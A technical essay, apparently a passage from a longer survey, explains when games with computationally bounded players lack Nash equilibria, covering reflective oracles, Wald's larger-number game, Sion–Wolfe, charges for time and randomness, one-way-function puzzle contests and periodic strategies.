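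Meulemans and colleagues draw on earlier work with reflective oracles to build agents that consider all computable universes, and prove that these agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. The agents' prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, because much of the description can serve for both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior an agent's own strategy always carries some information about its environment, so there is no need to assume separately that the agents resemble each other.

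When the grain of truth holds, embedded agents converge to playing an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. This is weaker than reaching an embedded equilibrium, because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may remain wrong. For example, two identical agents might always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each believes that if it cooperated, the other would cooperate with probability below 1/3. Cooperating then seems worth less than the payoff of 1 that each gets by defecting, and neither agent sees evidence that its copy would have cooperated too, because neither ever cooperates.

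## In which games is there still no equilibrium?

Every finite game has an equilibrium, even if the players' machines cannot compute it or learn to play it. Nash's theorem guarantees this when each player has finitely many actions, can randomize among them without penalty, and gets a payoff that depends only on the actions chosen. If any of these conditions fails, the game may have no equilibrium.

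### The larger number wins

Suppose two players each name a whole number at the same time. Whoever names the larger number gets 1 and the other gets 0. If they tie, each gets 1/2. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) traces this game to a 1945 paper by the mathematician Abraham Wald.

The game has no equilibrium, and no good approximate one either. Whatever mixed strategy player 2 uses, there is a number N such that player 2 names N or more with probability below 1%. Player 1 can then win with probability above 99% by naming N. The same argument works for any smaller percentage, so each player can get a payoff as close to 1 as they like against any fixed strategy of the other. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player would therefore have to get at least 1 − ε. But the two payoffs add up to 1, so ε must be at least 1/2.

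*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) points out that Nash's theorem requires a compact set of actions, and the set in this game is not compact. The problem does not come from the players' machines, since a trivial program can name any given number. If the rules capped the numbers at a million, both players naming a million would be an equilibrium.

A game with compact action sets can still lack an equilibrium if its payoffs are discontinuous. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2025), in *All Games Have Equilibria in Finitely Additive Strategies*, discuss a game that Sion and Wolfe published in 1957. Each player divides one unit of force between two battlefields, and player 2 has an extra half unit that must stay on the second. The larger force wins each battlefield. Player 1's payoff is 1, plus 1 for each battlefield player 1 wins and minus 1 for each one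 player 1 loses. Player 2's payoff is the negative of player 1's. The payoffs are discontinuous because a tiny change in how a player divides the force can change who wins a battlefield. Sion and Wolfe showed that the game has no ε-Nash equilibrium when ε is small enough.

Letting the players choose only from finite lists of divisions restores equilibrium, but the result depends on the lists, and making them finer doesn't lead to a single value. If both players have the same fine list, player 1 averages 2/5. If player 2 can put an amount slightly closer to half a unit on the first battlefield than player 1 can, but not exactly half, player 1 averages only 1/3.

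Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if the players may use finitely additive mixed strategies, which are more general than ordinary ones. With ordinary probabilities, the chance that a player names some whole number is the sum of the chances of naming 1, 2, 3 and so on. A finitely additive distribution has to obey this rule only for finitely many events at a time. It can give each number probability 0, so that the player's number exceeds any given number with probability 1.

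In the larger-number game, any two such distributions can form an equilibrium, but they do not determine who wins. *All Games Have Equilibria* shows that the outcome could be anything from a certain win for player 1 to a certain win for player 2. No machine can play these strategies either, because a coin-flipping machine that stops with probability 1 must name at least one number with positive probability.

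### Charging for time

Fortnow and Santhanam recover an approximate equilibrium that machines can play. Their players choose coin-flipping Turing machines, and each step of computing reduces a player's remaining payoff by a fixed fraction. If the fraction is 0.001, a machine that writes a 10,000-digit binary number keeps less than 0.005% of its original payoff.

Long computations are therefore worth almost nothing, and a finite set of machines can come close to any payoff a machine could earn. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when the players choose only from this set. That equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the full game, where ε is the sum of the two players' fractions. The argument holds for every two-player game with bounded payoffs whose actions can be listed.

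In the larger-number game, the players gain little from this equilibrium. As the charge per step shrinks, they write longer and longer numbers, and in the limit both payoffs are 0. If player 2's computer is always much faster, there are also equilibria in which player 2 wins.

Even with a charge for each step, a game may have no approximate equilibrium if its payoffs are unbounded. Suppose a player who names i gets 2ⁱ, whatever the other player does. Adding a binary digit doubles i and so squares the payoff, while the charge for the extra step takes away only a small fraction of it. Each player can always do better by writing a longer number, so this game has no approximate equilibrium.

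### Time limits with no maximum

Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, create a similar contest out of puzzles based on a one-way function. Such a function is easy to compute, but an efficient machine given its value for a random input has at most a tiny chance of finding an input that produces that value. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different, which is an open problem.

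Each player chooses one machine to play a whole sequence of games, numbered n = 1, 2, 3, .... The machine's running time must be polynomial in n. Halpern and colleagues ignore gains that shrink faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. Otherwise a player trying to guess a secret could always do slightly better by guessing a few more times, and there would be no best response even in very simple games.

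In game n, both players receive the same list of about log₂ n puzzles. For puzzle i, they see the function's value for a random string of about i × log₂ n bits and must find a string with that value. The player who solves more puzzles gains at the other's expense. There are about nⁱ strings to try for puzzle i, so each puzzle takes about n times as long to solve by brute force as the one before.

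Suppose both players' machines take at most n² steps. If the function is hard enough to invert, neither machine has a real chance of solving any puzzle from number 120 onwards. Either player could switch to a machine that solves the first 121 puzzles by brute force. That machine takes about n¹²² steps, which is still polynomial, and solves more puzzles than the opponent's. The same argument works for any exponent in place of 2. So no two polynomial-time machines are in equilibrium, or even in ε-Nash equilibrium.

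This proof requires the function to be exponentially hard to invert. When the input has k bits, a machine that runs for up to 2^(k/30) steps must have less than a 1 in 2^(k/10) chance of inverting it. The result also concerns enormous n, because a game has 121 puzzles only if n is above 2¹²⁰. Halpern and colleagues nevertheless see a similar arms race in Bitcoin mining, where miners compete to solve cryptographic puzzles with ever more powerful hardware.

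Each game in the sequence is finite and has an equilibrium in which both players solve every puzzle. But the sequence as a whole has no equilibrium, because the players must use polynomial-time machines and there is no largest power of n. *On the existence of Nash Equilibrium in games with resource-bounded players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2019) proves that every sequence of this kind does have an ε-Nash equilibrium if the players can use any Turing machine. An unrestricted machine has time to search each finite game for an approximate equilibrium and play its part of the first one it finds.

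A time limit can also change the equilibrium without removing it. Suppose game n has a single puzzle with an n-bit input, and a player wins by being the only one to solve it. With unlimited time, both players solve it. In polynomial time, neither has a noticeable chance of solving it, so both submitting a random guess is an equilibrium.

### Charging for randomness

In the machine games of *Algorithmic Rationality*, players choose machines, and their payoffs depend on the cost of computing as well as on the actions. The cost may reflect a machine's running time, memory, size or use of random bits. For example, suppose a player gets $2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to answer. The player should always work out the answer if computing is free, but should decline if the number is so large that the calculation would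 cost more than $1.

Halpern and Pass show that even a game with only a few actions can have no equilibrium when computation reduces players' payoffs. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both 0. Each player's payoff is then reduced by 1 if their machine is deterministic or by 2 if it randomizes.

Let player 2 choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Before the charge, player 1's three actions earn the following:

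| Player 1's action | Expected payoff before the charge |
|---|---|
| Rock | s − p |
| Paper | r − s |
| Scissors | p − r |

A mixture of the three earns a weighted average of these payoffs, so it never earns more than the best single reply. A machine that randomizes also has 1 more deducted from its payoff. If player 1 randomizes, it can therefore gain at least 1 by switching to the best single reply. The same is true of player 2, so neither player randomizes in equilibrium.

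If neither player randomizes, either could gain 1 after a tie by switching to the action that beats the opponent's, and a player who loses could gain 2 the same way. In every case some player can gain at least 1, so the game has no Nash equilibrium and no ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 1.

The game still has no exact equilibrium if the extra charge for randomizing is much smaller, such as 0.01, because a player who randomizes could save 0.01 by always playing the best single reply. But if both players choose each action with probability 1/3, neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching, so they are in an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01.

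Nash's proof fails here because the set of best responses is no longer convex. The charge is higher for a mixture of two best responses than for either one alone.

Equilibrium can also fail if long calculations lower a player's payoff but coin flips don't. Suppose a machine's first 10,000 steps don't affect its payoff but later steps lower it. A machine that always stops within 10,000 steps uses at most 10,000 fair coin flips, so it chooses each action with a probability that is a whole number divided by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This can never be exactly 1/3, so the machine can't play the probabilities that equilibrium requires. A machine that sometimes runs longer can't be part of an equilibrium either, because it would do better by always playing the best single action, which earns at least as much before any deduction and takes no more than 10,000 steps.

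Here, too, players can get very close to an equilibrium. A player can flip a fair coin twice and choose rock for two heads, paper for heads then tails, and scissors for tails then heads. After two tails the player tries again, up to a limit of 10,000 flips, and plays rock if all of them come up tails. An opponent can gain only about 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ from this slight preference for rock. Matching Pennies still has an exact equilibrium under the same costs, because each player needs only one fair flip.

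### When equilibrium returns

There is again an equilibrium if players can randomize without penalty. Halpern and Pass start with a finite set of deterministic machines. A player may choose one of them at random, with any computable probabilities, and is penalized only for running the chosen machine. An equilibrium then exists if the game's payoffs and probabilities are computable and each machine can receive only finitely many inputs.

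The proof treats each deterministic machine as an action in an ordinary finite game whose payoffs already include the cost of running the machines. By Nash's theorem, this game has an equilibrium, and the Tarski–Seidenberg argument shows that it has one with computable probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors" with probability 1/3, and 1 is subtracted from its payoff whichever machine it uses.

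Players might not lose any payoff for randomizing if a mixed strategy describes what other players believe, because then no one has to flip a coin. On this view, which Halpern and Pass take from the game theorist Robert Aumann, each player uses a deterministic machine, and the probabilities express the other players' uncertainty about which one.

Some games still have an equilibrium when players are penalized for complexity, because one of their equilibria needs no randomization. In *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026), players use finite automata and lose a fixed amount of payoff for each state. A machine that always defects needs only one state, and two such machines are in equilibrium however large the penalty. This is the only equilibrium once the penalty per state exceeds the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual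 defection, which is 2 for the payoffs used earlier.

Charging players for computation can also create equilibria. Suppose two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times. Without a charge, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. Halpern and Pass consider a version with a charge for memory. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Tit for tat needs no memory, because the machine receives the opponent's last move as its input. Before the charge, the best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This gains 2 in that round, but the player needs memory to count the rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain is worth only about 0.00005, so even a charge of 0.0001 makes it an equilibrium for both players to use tit for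 tat.

### Is a missing equilibrium informative?

Halpern and Pass describe the failure of standard results such as Nash's theorem as a feature of their framework. They argue that theorists should reconsider basic concepts when computation reduces players' utility, and that a missing equilibrium may reflect something real about how people play. People find it hard to randomize, and there are tournaments and strategy books for rock-paper-scissors. Championship players clearly don't choose each action with probability 1/3, because that would give them no advantage over their opponents. A simple explanation is that randomizing reduces a player's utility.

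They also consider two objections. One is that a theory without an equilibrium doesn't help players decide what to do. They reply that an ε-Nash equilibrium always exists for some ε and can still be a useful guide. This reply is more convincing when the charge is small. In the version with charges of 1 and 2, ε has to be at least 1, which is as much as a player gets for winning.

The other objection is that the framework can explain anything, because one can make any computable strategies an equilibrium by assigning high enough costs to all the others. Halpern and Pass reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not optimal, because switching takes effort. They add that this gives players a reason to accept an ε-Nash equilibrium, since a gain of ε may not be worth the effort.

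This reply works only if someone can measure the costs separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Halpern and Pass suggest a test in which players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma see a counter showing how many rounds are left. If players behave differently with the counter, that would suggest that the effort of keeping count had affected their play.

Imperfect randomization may also be good enough when exploiting it would take opponents too much effort. In another example, a tennis player chooses where to serve, and the receiver may try to guess. Producing random bits takes a lot of effort, so the server expands a few of them into a long sequence that only looks random. Finding a pattern would take the receiver more effort than the guesses could be worth, so the server keeps using the sequence and the receiver doesn't try to guess. Standard cryptographic conjectures imply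 that suitable sequences exist.

### Matching Pennies with a prize for leftover time

Halpern, Pass and Reichman also show that a fixed time limit can rule out equilibrium. Two players use machines that can take at most T steps, where T is greater than 2. Flipping a coin and printing a character each take at least one step. The machines first play Matching Pennies, then use their remaining steps to print as many characters as they can. The loser of each part pays the winner 1, but nobody pays for the second part if both print the same number of characters.

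Let T be 100. A machine with its choice of heads or tails built in needs one step to show its coin and can then print 99 characters. A machine that flips a coin first can print at most 98. Suppose that at least one player flips a coin:

- If the opponent prints 99 characters, a player who flips a coin loses the second part. By switching to the best fixed choice and printing 99, the player does at least as well in Matching Pennies and ties the second part, which gains 1.
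- If both print fewer than 99, at least one of them is not winning the second part. That player can switch to the best fixed choice, print 99 characters and win it, which gains at least 1.

So neither player flips a coin in equilibrium. But without coin flips, the loser of Matching Pennies can gain 2 by showing the other side of their penny. Some player can therefore always gain at least 1 by changing strategy, and the game has no ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 1.

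A higher limit does not help, because even if a coin flip uses only one step in a million, that step can still decide who wins the second part. In rock-paper-scissors with a small charge, by contrast, the players could come close to equilibrium.

Limiting the players to finitely many machines, for example by capping the number of states, does not guarantee an equilibrium either. Nash's theorem covers finite sets of actions because players can mix them freely, but here a player can mix only by using a machine that flips coins, and those flips use up steps. With unlimited time, both players could flip a coin and still print as many characters as the rules permit.

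### Players that repeat a fixed sequence

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) studies players that cannot randomize. Each player commits in advance to a sequence of actions that eventually repeats forever, and gets the average payoff over all rounds. A player's computing power determines the length of the repeating part, called the period. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails contains each side half the time, as a fair coin's flips do on average, but anyone who knows the sequence can predict every choice.

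Matching Pennies has no equilibrium if both sequences must have the same period. In any pair of such sequences, one player gets an average of at most 1/2. That player could switch to a sequence with the same period that wins every round, and would gain at least 1/2, however long the period is.

If the periods differ slightly, the alignment of the two sequences shifts with each repetition. Suppose player 1 repeats a sequence of 10 actions with 5 heads, and player 2 repeats one of 11 actions with 5 heads. Because 10 and 11 have no common factor, every position in one sequence meets every position in the other equally often. Each player therefore gets the same average payoff as against an opponent who chooses at random with the same frequencies. Player 1 averages 1/2 and could get 6/11 by always playing tails, a gain of about 0.045. Player 2 has nothing to gain. With longer periods, the possible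 gain shrinks towards 0.

Li and Deng consider players whose periods grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to 0. They prove that such players can reach, in the limit, an equilibrium of every finite two-player game exactly when their periods always differ from some stage onwards. Equal periods are a problem because Nash's theorem assumes that the players randomize independently, and two sequences with the same period can be perfectly coordinated.

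If players may also choose any period up to their maximum, Matching Pennies again has no equilibrium. Suppose player 1's period is at least as long as player 2's. Player 1 could copy player 2's repeating sequence and win every round, so if its current average is at most 2/3, it can gain at least 1/3. If its average is higher, player 2 gets less than 1/3 and could get more than 2/3 by switching every action to the opposite one. In both cases, one player can gain at least 1/3. If player 2's period is longer, the same argument applies with the roles exchanged.

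Li and Deng ask whether AI agents with the same beliefs would trade with each other, and they interpret a failure to reach equilibrium as a form of trade. But the players in their model exchange nothing and choose their sequences before the game starts. The theorems therefore establish when an equilibrium exists, but are much less informative about how a market would behave.

### Why a reflective oracle does not help

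Players who use a reflective oracle reach an equilibrium when their payoffs depend only on the actions they take. In a machine game, payoffs also depend on how a player chooses an action.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors use the oracle to compare their actions, and a random answer from the oracle lowers a player's payoff by 1, just as any other randomization does. The reduction is the same whichever action the oracle returns, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The oracle therefore makes both players choose each action with probability 1/3, as in the ordinary game. But either player could gain 1 by switching to "always rock", which also wins as often as it loses against this opponent and avoids the reduction.

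A player could instead use the oracle to choose between whole programs, taking into account how much each program's computation reduces the player's payoff. The best fixed program always does better than a program that randomizes, so the players choose among "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". They can be in equilibrium only if they make this choice at random. If choosing at random also reduces their payoffs, they would again do better without it. If it doesn't, Halpern and Pass's theorem applies because randomizing no longer reduces payoffs, but the players are now in a game with different payoffs.

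The proof that rock-paper-scissors with this charge has no equilibrium only compares payoffs. It doesn't require the players' strategies to be computable, so it also covers programs that use an oracle. The same is true with the prize for leftover time, if consulting the oracle takes at least one step, as flipping a coin does.

In the contest with one-way functions, however, payoffs depend only on which puzzles the players solve, and a reflective oracle would restore equilibrium. As with other NP problems, a player can find a solution bit by bit by querying the oracle on whether any string with a given beginning solves the puzzle. Both players can then solve every puzzle in polynomial time, and neither can do better than that.
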